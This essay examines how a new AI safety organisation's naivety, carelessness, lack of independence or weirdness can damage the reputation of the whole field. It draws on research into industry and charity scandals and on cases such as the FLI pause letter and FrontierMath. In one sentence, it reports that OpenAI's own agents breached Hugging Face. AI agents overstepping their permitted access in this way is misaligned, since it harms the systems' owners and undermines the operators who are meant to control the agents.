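# Reputational risks of new AI safety organisations and how founders try to reduce them

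## What is the worry about new AI safety organisations?

AI safety organisations work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some study how AI models work inside or test them for dangerous abilities, while others draft legislation, brief officials, train young researchers or campaign for a halt to AI development. Many are small and young, and people in the field have worried for years that a new one might do more harm than good. If its founders seem naive, careless or strange, or if they behave badly, officials, donors and AI companies may think less of everyone else who works on the problem. In 2021, someone asked the founders of Nonlinear, which planned to fund and incubate AI safety projects, about this risk.

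### One network or many groups?

The field began among people who mostly knew each other. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* starts its history in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He first wanted to speed up the arrival of machines more capable than people, but the institute turned to their dangers in 2005. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study threats to human survival. Members of the two groups argued on the same mailing lists for over a decade, and a wider circle gathered on LessWrong, a shared blog that grew around Yudkowsky's essays. Some of its readers went on to run AI companies. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman reportedly organised a LessWrong reading group in an earlier job.

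Most of the money came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, dates the movement to 2009, when two Oxford philosophers asked people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Many of its members later took up longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. A catastrophe caused by AI would harm future generations as well as the present one. The EA-linked foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, began a programme on AI risk in 2016. According to Campos and Schiff, it had given the field about $330 million by 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 to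 technical safety, security, and recruiting and training new people.

The number of donors has grown. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and a fund that AI companies support among the funders of a single research organisation. But the funders also fund one another, and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) warns that the same dollars may therefore appear in more than one row of its tables.

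From outside, these organisations can look like a single operation. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked organisations that push for tougher regulation. Personal ties add to this impression. Holden Karnofsky, who built Open Philanthropy's AI programme, now works at the AI company Anthropic and is married to its president.

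Members tend to see something much looser. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, Zachary Robinson, called it "false to say EA is AI safety" and pointed out that global health has long received much more of the movement's money. There are also disagreements inside the field. Some people think Anthropic and OpenAI take the danger more seriously than their rivals, while others blame those two companies most for speeding AI up. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, attacks EA from nearly the opposite side to Sacks, as too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, found two different camps behind the "pro-safety" money in the American midterm elections. One draws on Anthropic's money and wants binding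 rules for the leading laboratories. The other, whose backers include teachers' unions, wants to make AI industry money a political liability.

I think the evidence suggests that both views have some merit, but the outsiders' view matters more for a founder because outsiders decide whom to blame.

Blame from outsiders produces a reputational spillover, in which one organisation's conduct or image changes how outsiders see or treat other organisations. The literature on this subject treats this as the central danger.

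### Worse than not starting

Downside risk is the chance that a project leaves the world worse than if nobody had started it, rather than just wasting some time and money. The standard treatment is *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that grew up within EA. Its example is a first-year medical student who comes across an injured pedestrian, announces that he knows first aid and takes charge. He seems to be helping, but a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance now doesn't, and the patient loses the care of an experienced doctor. Judging the student means comparing what happened with what would have happened without him.

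That comparison is hard to make even after the fact, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. 80,000 Hours adds that the ambulance might have gone to someone in a worse state, which would change the result again. A similar dispute in AI safety concerns Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. According to Campos and Schiff, critics say the grant helped OpenAI speed up dangerous technology, while defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some influence over its safety work.

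Reputational damage is only one way a new organisation can do harm. It can divert money and staff from better uses. It can also crowd out other people's projects, which might have been better than its own. For example, 80,000 Hours thinks that announcing its plan to research careers delayed others in EA from starting something similar. A new organisation can also spread dangerous information, for instance by publicising that a technology can be used as a weapon, which alerts people who would use it that way.

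### What makes a field fragile

80,000 Hours does not think these risks are equally serious everywhere. It expects them to concentrate in what it calls fragile fields, and gives six conditions:

- The field is new and has no settled reputation or direction.
- Feedback is poor, so people cannot tell whether they are succeeding.
- Experts disagree, the problem is hard to measure, and outsiders judge it by the people involved.
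- The work brings conflict with another group, which could use one mistake to discredit everyone.
- Uncovering or spreading sensitive information can cause harm.
- Things are already going unexpectedly well, so a random shock is more likely to hurt than to help.

Global health seems relatively safe because it is huge, most people accept it as legitimate, and its workers can often measure success. AI policy and strategy "might be the very riskiest" area that 80,000 Hours recommends, because people dispute its legitimacy, its reputation is unsettled, success is hard to measure, and much of the work is coordinating groups with conflicting interests.

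The article containing that ranking first appeared in October 2018. 80,000 Hours later revised it, and the current text mentions events of December 2022. *New article*, the original 80,000 Hours announcement, relied on the argument that when a problem is neglected, the first few people to work on it have an outsized influence on its reputation, on who else joins, and on early choices that are hard to undo.

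Very little of that neglect remains. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Gage counts $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused political committees in the 2026 midterms, $44.4 million of it from the "pro-safety" side. A start-up with four staff can hardly set the first impression of a field whose warnings the president has publicly called a hoax. But it could do so in a profession or a state legislature where nobody has met anyone from the field. *Types of downside risks of longtermism-relevant policy, field-building, and comms work* is closer to the right scale, because it warns of bad first impressions "in some communities" rather than in the world at large.

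The worry about poor feedback has held up better. Extinction can happen at most once, so funders have to rely on indirect signs of progress, and Campos and Schiff describe how Lightcone Infrastructure, a central organisation in the field, closed one of its main programmes over serious doubts about whether it had helped or done harm. Technical research is probably easier to judge than it was, since more of it now consists of experiments. *A genealogy of AI safety* puts work on foundations and strategy at 67% of the field's notable events in 2005–2013 and 6% by 2024–2026. There is no similar reason to be confident about judging policy work. Even election results are hard to interpret. All eleven candidates whom the populist committees targeted lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than forty House seats, and Gage herself advises care in reading the result.

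Concern about AI risk is no longer limited to a few bloggers. In 2023 hundreds of professors and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but they did not agree on how to reduce it. Researchers still call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that they have not settled which problems matter most, and funders have often had to back people without the usual credentials because none existed. Outsiders who cannot rely on expert consensus or credentials will keep judging the work by the people who do it.

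Conflict is the condition that has plainly grown worse. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026, and Forlini interprets the campaign against EA as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. The episode shows that the field has powerful opponents who could exploit a new organisation's blunder. But the officials were attacking a movement and its ideas, not a blunder of this kind, so the episode doesn't show how much difference one would make.

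Sensitive information remains a hazard, and some safety organisations now work very close to it. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's own agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in the safety non-profit Redwood Research to help investigate. It is unclear whether things are going "unexpectedly well", because public opinion has moved towards the field in polls while the federal government has moved against it.

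On balance, AI safety still looks fragile in 2026, more because it is exposed to opponents than because it is obscure. A new organisation has less power to define the field than in 2018, but more opponents can use what it does against the field. There will also be more new organisations. Coefficient Giving now makes decisions faster and has launched Project Tailwind to encourage more ambitious new AI safety initiatives.

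### Reputation and relationships

"Reputational damage" often refers both to harm to what strangers think of the field and to harm to its relationships, which determine who will still take a meeting, share data or cooperate. 80,000 Hours gives the hypothetical example of an enthusiast who visits every millionaire likely to be interested in a new idea without having thought through the objections. The donors decline and become less likely to meet the next person with a similar plan, though the public never hears of it. The grantmaker Asya Bergal raised a similar concern about work with policymakers, listing among its risks that people who care about the long-term future might come to seem "undesirable to work with".

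A safety organisation with a poor public image can still be sought out by AI companies. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a foundation with roots in a movement whose public reputation was already badly damaged, yet OpenAI asked Redwood for help with a security breach. This is only one case, and a company dealing with a breach may have cared about little except competence.

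Bad relationships can also undermine good work. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, who realised in 1847 that doctors could save patients by washing their hands. Infections on his unit fell sharply, but after miscommunications and political fights within the hospital, his colleagues came to regard him as a crank and dropped the practice. Campos and Schiff find that the AI safety field formed unusually strong ties with AI companies but largely failed to build them with AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as bias and loss of privacy and might have been more natural allies. Disputes over public attention and funding left resentment on both sides.

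Damaged relationships are also much harder to observe than public scandals. Donors who decline a meeting seldom say that an earlier visitor put them off, and officials who stop replying to emails give no reason. Any record of harm to the field will therefore miss most of these cases and overrepresent public scandals, above all the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was then the best-known face of EA.

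## How does one organisation's reputation affect the others?

Most officials, donors and journalists come across only a handful of AI safety organisations, and they judge the next one they meet by their general impression of those.

### Averages and first impressions

Suppose an official knows three AI safety groups and rates each of them 8 out of 10. A fourth group sends her a badly researched proposal, and she rates it 2. Her average rating falls to 6.5. A colleague who already knew a hundred groups rated 8 would see the average fall only to 7.94, and would hardly notice. More generally, if someone knows n groups rated 8, adding one rated 2 lowers the average by 6/(n + 1).

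The arithmetic assumes that the official puts all the groups in one category, gives each the same weight, and uses the average to judge groups she hasn't met. Equal weight is the least realistic of these assumptions, because people remember a scandal better than a competent report. If the bad group counts for as much as twenty ordinary ones, the average drops to 7.0 even for the colleague who knows a hundred groups. A famous group probably also counts for more. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Spillover Effect From Red Cross Scandals Stirs Concerns* (2015) suggests that the American Red Cross may have an outsize influence on how people see non-profits in general, because it is well known and the government watches it closely.

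The official has no reason to lower her scores for the three groups she already knows, because as far as she can tell, each still deserves its 8. The damage falls on groups she hasn't met, which will include most of the new ones. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* describes a theory of this kind by the economist Jean Tirole. Outsiders can't observe each member of a group clearly, so they judge members partly by what they know about the group's past, and newcomers can suffer for things that other members did before they arrived.

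People who know no groups are the easiest to put off, because the first one they meet determines their whole average rating. If they rate it 2, they will have to meet five groups they rate 8 before their average reaches 7. 80,000 Hours argues that most people won't look that long, because they give an organisation very little attention. Journalists also often draw on earlier coverage, so an old description keeps reaching new readers.

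In its early days, 80,000 Hours promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job, often in finance, in order to donate much of the salary. It did so to get some easy publicity, though it wasn't confident that this was the best option. Both 80,000 Hours and the wider EA movement became known for the idea. 80,000 Hours has since issued several statements saying that most people should not earn to give, but it reports that many people still think this is its top recommendation. It gives no figures, so the size of the problem is unclear. The problem arose without any scandal, because 80,000 Hours had publicised a reasonable idea before settling its views.

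Decent work can lower an average too. If the official's fourth group were worth 7, it would add something useful and still bring her score down to 7.75. 80,000 Hours compares this to a CV, on which five papers in top journals may look better alone than next to ten papers that no journal would accept. In a young field, any paper may be the first that a promising student reads, and a mediocre one may send that student elsewhere. The CV comparison is only an illustration, though, and 80,000 Hours also warns against letting perfectionism prevent useful contributions. A field can get more done while its average falls, and people who want to use the research rather than judge the field can skip the weaker papers.

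### Guilt by association

Outsiders can judge an organisation by the average of its group only if it seems to belong to one. AI safety organisations often seem to belong together, because many have the same funders and hire from the same circle of people. Even a shared label may be enough. *Once bitten, twice shy* (Chou, Myung and Hsu, 2022) reports six studies of people who had recently perceived a betrayal of trust. These people were less willing to trust a new party from the offender's group, even if the two shared only a group name. The effect appeared in economic games and in actual donations to charities, but the distrust did not extend to parties outside the group.

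Outsiders may also treat organisations alike because telling them apart is too much trouble. Barnett and King cite the American government, which couldn't work out which companies had filled particular toxic waste dumps and so charged all chemical producers a fee for the clean-up. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, brokers complained that underwriters turned away any business associated with chemicals, including operations that posed no hazard to the public. An official who has had trouble with one AI safety group could likewise refuse to meet any of them, even while knowing that they differ.

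The averaging example also leaves out the field's opponents, who want the official to reach a low score. They have good reason to show her only the field's worst member, and they may not even need a particularly bad example. Barnett and King note that activists angry about working conditions in the coffee and shoe industries targeted Starbucks and Nike, whose suppliers treated workers no worse than their rivals' suppliers did, and in some cases better. If opponents choose targets by fame, good conduct only partly protects a well-known organisation.

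Experiments give some support to the worry that one naive fundraiser can make a donor less willing to trust the next. McCombs School of Business' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust* describes 21 studies by Annabelle Roberts and two colleagues, with nearly 12,000 participants. In ten, people played online games for cash and then decided whether to trust a new partner. In the others, they read about everyday situations, such as telling a co-worker a secret. A single bad experience made people less willing to trust a different person in a similar situation, and this effect was about twice as large as the increase in trust from a good experience.

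People in these studies may have been learning rationally from experience, as the official does when she updates her average. But Schwerter found that rational learning could not explain a gap in trust between people who had good social experiences and people who had bad ones. The gap disappeared when the experiment removed the social side of the experience.

Roberts's studies are only loosely comparable to a bad fundraising meeting, though. Participants had dealt with someone who exploited them or let them down, whereas a founder who hasn't thought through the obvious objections has only annoyed the donor by wasting an hour of their time. The effect is probably weaker in that case.

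### Why the founder pays only part of the cost

One organisation's decisions can damage the reputations of others, much as a factory that pollutes a river harms towns downstream. Economists call such harm to people outside a decision an externality. Barnett and King use the term "reputation commons" for a reputation that several organisations share and any one of them can damage.

Suppose a founder in a field of ten organisations is considering a publicity campaign with an even chance of success. If it succeeds, her organisation will gain $3 million in new grants. If it fails, donors will take $1 million away from every organisation, including hers. On average, her organisation can expect to gain $1 million (half of $3 million, minus half of $1 million). A founder who considers only her own organisation's finances will therefore run the campaign, even though the field as a whole can expect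 to lose $3.5 million.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that success helps no other organisation. If a successful campaign also brought each of the other nine organisations $1 million, the field could expect to gain $1 million and the campaign would be worth running. That benefit to the others is a positive externality. A founder who ignores her effect on other organisations will take too many risks with the field's reputation and put too little effort into work that improves it.

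Founders bear consequences for their own mistakes. Archambeault and Webber's *Fraud survival in nonprofit organizations* followed 115 non-profits after a fraud was discovered, and more than a quarter did not survive. Non-profits may have more to lose than companies. UQ Business School (2020) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, about organisations that committed fraud, exploited women or used unethical labour practices. Participants generally trusted non-profits more initially, but their trust fell further when the offender was a non-profit than when it was a company. So founders already have strong reasons to avoid fraud. They have less incentive to avoid smaller lapses, because a young organisation can survive them even though they make officials less patient with the field.

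AI safety founders also differ from factory owners in that most presumably want the rest of the field to succeed. A founder who cares as much about the other nine organisations as about her own would take their losses into account and cancel the campaign. Good intentions reduce the externality but don't remove it, because she can only consider losses she knows about, and many stay hidden.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

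Barnett and King's research is the most detailed test of whether organisations in the same industry share a reputation. They used newspaper reports to identify 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. For each accident, they looked at the share prices of the other companies with chemical operations, from a sample of 735 firms. They estimated how each share would normally have moved with the market over the five days after the accident, and attributed any difference to the accident.

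An accident in the chemical industry with an average number of injuries (three or four) cost the company responsible about 1.4% of its share price. Other companies with plants in the same line of business lost about 0.15%, and a further 0.83% if an employee had died. An average accident cost these other companies about 0.3% before the Bhopal disaster and about 1.1% between Bhopal and the end of the 1980s. This loss became negligible after the industry launched Responsible Care, a programme of voluntary rules that required companies to open their plants to visitors and explain the risks to people living nearby.

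Barnett and King left Bhopal out of the calculation, so they were measuring how investors who already had a catastrophe in mind reacted to ordinary accidents. A vice president at Dow Chemical recalled realising that his company could have the best safety performance in the world and still suffer when another company had an accident.

After Responsible Care began, accidents at member companies did less harm to the rest of the industry than before. Members were no better protected than non-members against accidents at other companies, so when a company joined, the benefit went mostly to the others. This effect is hard to interpret because earlier research had found that members did not cut pollution any faster than other companies. Barnett and King suggest that the programme worked by giving the public more information, which made accidents less of a shock, but they did not measure how much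 the companies communicated.

The figures warrant some caution. Only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal, so the 0.3% estimate rests on very few accidents. Many other things also changed between 1980 and 2000. Barnett and King checked whether investors were forgetting Bhopal as the years passed and found no significant sign of it, but that is only one of the other possible explanations.

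Other industries show a similar pattern. Barnett and King cite earlier research in which one company's drug recall lowered the combined share price of fifty rivals by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall.

### When a charity misbehaves

AI safety organisations are more like charities than chemical companies, since most of them depend on donations. The research on charity scandals is much less consistent than the research on chemical companies.

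*Charity Misconduct on Public Health Issues Impairs Willingness to Offer Help* (Yin, Mao and Ke, 2021) reports four experiments in China. In one, 440 people read an invented news story about a charity that had either spent donations properly or misused them. Average willingness to give to that charity was 72 out of 100 after the good story and 6 after the bad one. For a charity of the participant's own choice, the averages were 76 and 70. The spillover was real but about a tenth as large as the damage to the offending charity. It may be smaller still, because no group rated charities without first reading a story, and part of the six-point gap could come from the good story raising people's willingness to give.

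Another of their experiments found no harm to a specific charity with a good record. One group read about a well-run charity, rated it, and then read about a dishonest one. When they rated the well-run charity again, their willingness to donate to it rose from 74 to 76. A separate group read about the dishonest charity first. The well-run one looked better to them by comparison, and they rated their willingness to donate to it at 84.

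This fits the averaging example, in which the official still gives an 8 to groups she knows. But most participants were students, and they knew the news was hypothetical. Yin and colleagues also found that people who had read about misconduct gave a little less money to a stranger in a game unrelated to charity. This result is hard to reconcile with Chou and colleagues' finding that distrust stays within a named group. The story may have put people in a less generous mood, or they may have guessed what the experimenters wanted, since each person read both versions.

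*Collective Reputations Affect Donations to Nonprofits* (Grant and Potoski, 2015) examines donations to 3,413 American charities from 1993 to 2008. The website Charity Navigator rates charities and shows each rating beside those of similar charities in the same region. Donations to a charity rose and fell with the ratings of these peers. Grant and Potoski think this happened because charities changed their fundraising in response to their peers' ratings, not because donors reacted to the ratings.

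*Impact of Sanctioning* (Mayo, 2024) found that public advisories about charities had no effect on donations on average, although the charities responded by spending more on their programmes. If donors don't give less to a charity named in a warning, they are unlikely to give less to similar charities because of it.

Some scandals benefit rivals. *Substitution and Stigma* (Hungerman, 2013) examined how the sexual abuse scandal in the American Catholic Church affected other churches. Non-Catholic participation rose, whereas it should have fallen if the scandal had given religion in general a bad name. Hungerman estimates that the scandal sent about $3 billion in donations to other faiths. People who left often chose something quite unlike Catholicism, and Baptist churches gained significantly. These gains may not have lasted. Religion Dispatches' *How to Make Nones and Lose Money* describes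 a later study by Nicholas Bottan and Ricardo Perez-Truglia, in which some Catholics joined other denominations during the first three years after a local scandal but later ended up with no religion.

*Nearly 1 in 4 Donors Stop Giving After Learning of Sexual Harassment* (2020) reports a survey of more than 3,000 adults in the United States and Canada. Of the donors who had learned of harassment at a particular charity, 22% said they no longer gave to it and 17% said they gave less. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donor Anger at Sexual Harassment Hurts Charities Even Where Abuse Didn't Happen* adds that nearly 39% of these donors did not give the money to a similar charity with a better reputation. The similar charities missed out on new donations, but these figures don't show that they lost their own donors.

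### Which findings apply to AI safety?

The percentages from the chemical industry don't apply to AI safety non-profits. Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn, and these non-profits have no shares and usually no profits. An explosion that injures workers is also a much clearer signal than a clumsy policy brief. Barnett and King left out fifteen accidents that injured nobody, because these were too minor to affect even the responsible company's share price. Most mistakes by a four-person start-up are probably similarly minor, and outsiders will never hear of them.

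The change after Bhopal may well carry over to AI safety. A field that has recently had a disaster is likely to suffer more from its next small error, and AI safety has had the collapse of FTX. Barnett and King also cite psychological research by Paul Slovic and Elke Weber on why some accidents cause more alarm than others. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because people feel they understand trains, whereas a small incident at a nuclear waste site can look like a warning of worse to come. Most officials are much less familiar with AI safety organisations than with railways, so a small incident at one of these organisations may look like a warning too.

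The charity research needs some adjustment when applied to the funders of AI safety organisations. Students reading a made-up story know nothing else about the charities in it. A foundation such as Coefficient Giving has examined many AI safety organisations and can look closely at the next one, so it is more like the colleague who knows a hundred groups. One weak newcomer should barely change its opinion of the others. Grant and Potoski's result is also a poor guide here because it concerns charities whose ratings appear side by side on a public website.

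The field depends on a few large funders. If thousands of small donors react differently to a scandal, their reactions partly cancel out, but a large foundation that leaves the field withdraws all its money.

Officials, journalists and new donors tend to know few AI safety organisations, if any, so one organisation's reputation may affect how they see the others. This spillover is most plausible in policy work, the press and fundraising beyond the usual donors, and least plausible among specialists who already read each other's research. No study has measured it directly in any of these settings.

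Hungerman's result suggests that some AI safety organisations could even gain from another's disgrace if outsiders can tell them apart. A donor who has lost faith in a protest group might switch to a technical laboratory. But if all AI safety organisations look alike to her, she may choose something quite different, as many former Catholics did, and give to global health instead.

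## Which impressions carry over to the rest of the field?

The person who questioned Nonlinear's founders in 2021 did not want them to seem naive, slapdash, non-expert or weird. Safety organisations also have to worry about seeming to lack independence from the AI companies. An outsider who notices one of these faults has reason to hold it against other organisations only if she expects them to share it. She might blame a list of fake signatures on one careless office. But if a belief strikes her as absurd and every group in the field holds it, she will think less of them all.

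### Naive

80,000 Hours gives an imaginary example of millionaires who lose patience with a whole field after one ill-prepared pitch, but there seems to be no public record of a real case. 80,000 Hours admits that it made some beginner's mistakes itself, including hiring too quickly, promoting itself before it had a product that suited its audience, and taking on too many things at once. It says most of these mistakes only slowed it down and did no permanent harm to EA.

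The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 is a more public example. The institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Many objections came from people who shared its worries. In *FLI open letter*, a discussion on LessWrong, one reader declined to sign because the letter told companies to spend the pause writing protocols that would make AI safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The reader doubted that such protocols existed and didn't want to have to explain later why they had signed. Another pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how GPT-4 worked, so nobody could tell what counted as more powerful.

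The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered the second point by suggesting that the pause could cover training runs above some threshold of computing power. This answer is workable, but it came out after the letter had attracted intense press coverage. The institute could have heard the objection earlier by showing a draft to a few sceptics. However, critics inside the field were so open about their doubts that an attentive reader would not have assumed that everyone in the field shared the institute's views.

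### Slapdash

The letter also made the institute look careless, because names appeared on the list of signatories before anyone had checked them. One was Sam Altman's, which made the head of OpenAI appear to be calling on his own company to stop work. When Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, asked about the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates, the institute's vice-president, Anthony Aguirre, replied that both were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name then appeared again, and the rapper Ja Rule's appeared at the top of the list. LessWrong readers also found false entries for Xi Jinping of the "Poeple's Republic of China" and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The institute stopped displaying new names until it could catch up on checking them.

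The Future of Life Institute replied that someone had shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and that people had "incorrectly and maliciously" added names. It said it had since improved its process and that all the names at the top were genuine. The institute wasn't ready because of the leak, but holding each name back until someone had read it would still have stopped most of the fakes. A LessWrong reader who had helped run an earlier petition said they did this, with two organisers checking the new names every hour or two.

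The fake signatures made people doubt the real ones. Several people who work in AI told Gorrell that some of the names shocked them, and that they didn't trust any of the list because it was so hard to vet. Yet respected researchers such as Yoshua Bengio really had signed. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* covered the fake signatures, the second thoughts of real signatories and the disagreement among experts in a single story. A reader could easily have taken the clerical error as a reason to dismiss the warning.

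The harm doesn't seem to have lasted. The Future of Life Institute's later statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, has 134,015 signatures, and in 2026 Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with the institute. The institute now verifies email addresses, filters out spam and has a member of staff review the names. When the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published its statement on extinction later in 2023, it made signatories confirm their work email addresses and held names back for checking. One supporter complained that this meant new names were appearing too slowly while public attention faded.

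### Non-expert

Outsiders may object when people without relevant training decide what trained people should work on. When Nonlinear announced its plans in 2021, one reader noted that neither founder seemed to have a background in technical AI safety research, and asked why they thought they could judge which projects deserved priority.

The founders replied that they would start with non-technical projects, such as finding personal assistants for leading researchers. They planned to collect ideas from existing AI safety organisations instead of inventing their own, and they were looking for machine learning experts to advise them. One founder was studying machine learning but said she was very far from being able to contribute to it. Narrowing their claim in this way was sensible, because hiring assistants takes little technical knowledge. The objection still applied to choosing between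 research proposals, which would take much more.

The critics in this case were criticising two founders, not the field. An outsider might still generalise from them to the whole field, because few people in it have credentials and she has no easy way to tell a gifted amateur from a hopeless one.

An organisation that consults leading experts can still seem to lack expert support if other experts object. The Future of Life Institute consulted Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, before it published its letter. Reuters still reported, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), that four experts were unhappy that the letter cited their work. Margaret Mitchell, who used to oversee ethical AI research at Google, criticised the letter, which cited a paper of hers. An official who had read only the headline would have thought that AI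 experts opposed the letter.

80,000 Hours suggests that work is probably safe to publish if it can pass peer review at a respected journal or otherwise win expert approval. In doubtful cases, it recommends first sharing the work privately with a particular group. This advice suits research papers better than campaigns or funds, which journals don't review.

### Not independent

Some safety organisations measure what AI models can do, and others advise or criticise AI companies. This work is worth less if a company secretly pays for it. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, faced this problem with FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems.

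Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. According to Fortune (2025), earlier models solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25%, and a new version of Epoch's paper thanked OpenAI for its support. In January 2025 a contractor complained on LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. There were more than 60 of these mathematicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

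Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied under the post that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI laboratory was paying, and it had not told them which laboratory.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later described its agreement with OpenAI more fully. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI in public, but the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Some contributors still didn't know that an AI company was involved. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

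The secrecy also made o3's score harder to interpret. OpenAI had run the test itself, with access to most of the answers. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and that there was a separate set whose solutions OpenAI could not see. Epoch's lead mathematician said at about the same time that this set was still in development. He believed the score was genuine but could not vouch for it yet.

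Some readers thought a promise not to train on the FrontierMath problems didn't address the main concern. A company that can run a test whenever it likes can use it to compare many small experimental models and keep whatever works, which speeds up its research. Some contributors may have joined because they thought they were helping to warn the world about dangerous abilities. Another reader thought FrontierMath was probably still worth having, because the benefit of informing people outweighed the harm of faster progress.

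Readers directed most of their anger at Epoch and OpenAI. They asked who was funding Epoch's next benchmark, and one said that people would no longer trust it. Another drew up questions for Epoch about undisclosed funders and added that they seemed relevant to other organisations too, which was a small sign of spillover. These readers knew the field well and could tell Epoch apart from other organisations in it. An official who already suspects that safety groups are too close to the companies would find it easier to generalise, because the story would confirm her suspicion.

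### Weird

People call the field weird for at least three reasons. Its central idea, that machines might wipe out humanity, sounds like science fiction. Some of its members have unusual private lives. Others put people off, for example by talking in jargon or treating questions as a sign of stupidity. Only one of these may apply to a given founder, but critics often attack them together.

*Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) satirises AI safety researchers by asking readers to imagine that America had ignored its aviation engineers and paid new graduates and bloggers to study drone safety. These "Drone Safety Researchers" worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people. They share houses and go to drug-fuelled parties with employees of the drone companies they are supposed to check. They dismiss questions about how the dogs will get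 thumbs as ignorant, while real drones keep falling on shoppers.

The joke about the dogs assumes that the danger is absurd, which is the point in dispute. Greenwood's claims about parties and orgies concern a loosely defined crowd, and Greenwood admits to having only "broad theories" about how things got this way. Even if every story were true, the stories would not be evidence about whether AI is dangerous. They could bear on whether the researchers are independent, which is the most serious part of the essay. People who live with a company's staff may go easy on the company, even if they are conventional in every other way. The complaint that researchers neglect present harms also deserves an answer, whoever makes it.

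Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, is calmer and says his friends in the community have as much integrity as he does. He groups effective altruism, the rationalist community around LessWrong, AI safety and parts of the AI industry into one "EA formation". He suspects that its odd behaviour and its influence over AI both come from an abstract style of moral reasoning combined with a strong urge to act on its conclusions. He thinks it is pointless to argue about who belongs, so a founder would gain little with him by pointing out that she has never called herself an effective altruist.

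A founder's private quirks can also make a project's failure more newsworthy, even when they had nothing to do with it. 80,000 Hours gives the made-up example of a founder who turns out to be a keen fan of *My Little Pony*. The hobby makes the failure a better story, so more people hear about it.

### Is there a budget for weirdness?

In *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely*, Wildeford (2014) proposed treating weirdness as a limited currency. Someone who asks friends to give away half their income, turn vegan, freeze their bodies after death and support open borders will probably persuade them of nothing. Wildeford guessed that pushing just one of these ideas would work better, and advised readers to dress conventionally to save their points for what mattered. He said he did not find the evidence for this very strong.

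The idea resembles idiosyncrasy credit, a concept from social psychology. Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, defined it as how far members may depart from a group's expectations before the group punishes them. Members earn credit by being good at what the group does, or through qualities such as friendliness and status elsewhere. They lose it by behaving oddly, though someone with high status loses less for the same behaviour. When the balance reaches zero, the group no longer regards the person as a member. People have a separate balance in each group they belong to.

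Hollander's version differs from Wildeford's in two ways that matter to a founder. The first is that she can earn more credit. The second, as *Can you gain weirdness points* points out, is that a group grants credit to its own members. A founder visiting a ministry for the first time isn't a member, so years of good work in the AI safety field may have earned her no credit there.

Later experiments give the theory only partial support. In *Innovation Credit*, Abrams, Randsley de Moura and colleagues (2008) described group members to participants, including some who leaned towards a rival group's opinions. Participants gave future leaders with such opinions more freedom to change the group than they gave ordinary members. They did not give established or former leaders this extra freedom, although a long-serving leader should have built up the most credit. But the experiments did not test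 Hollander's theory directly, because participants did not know what these leaders had already done for the group.

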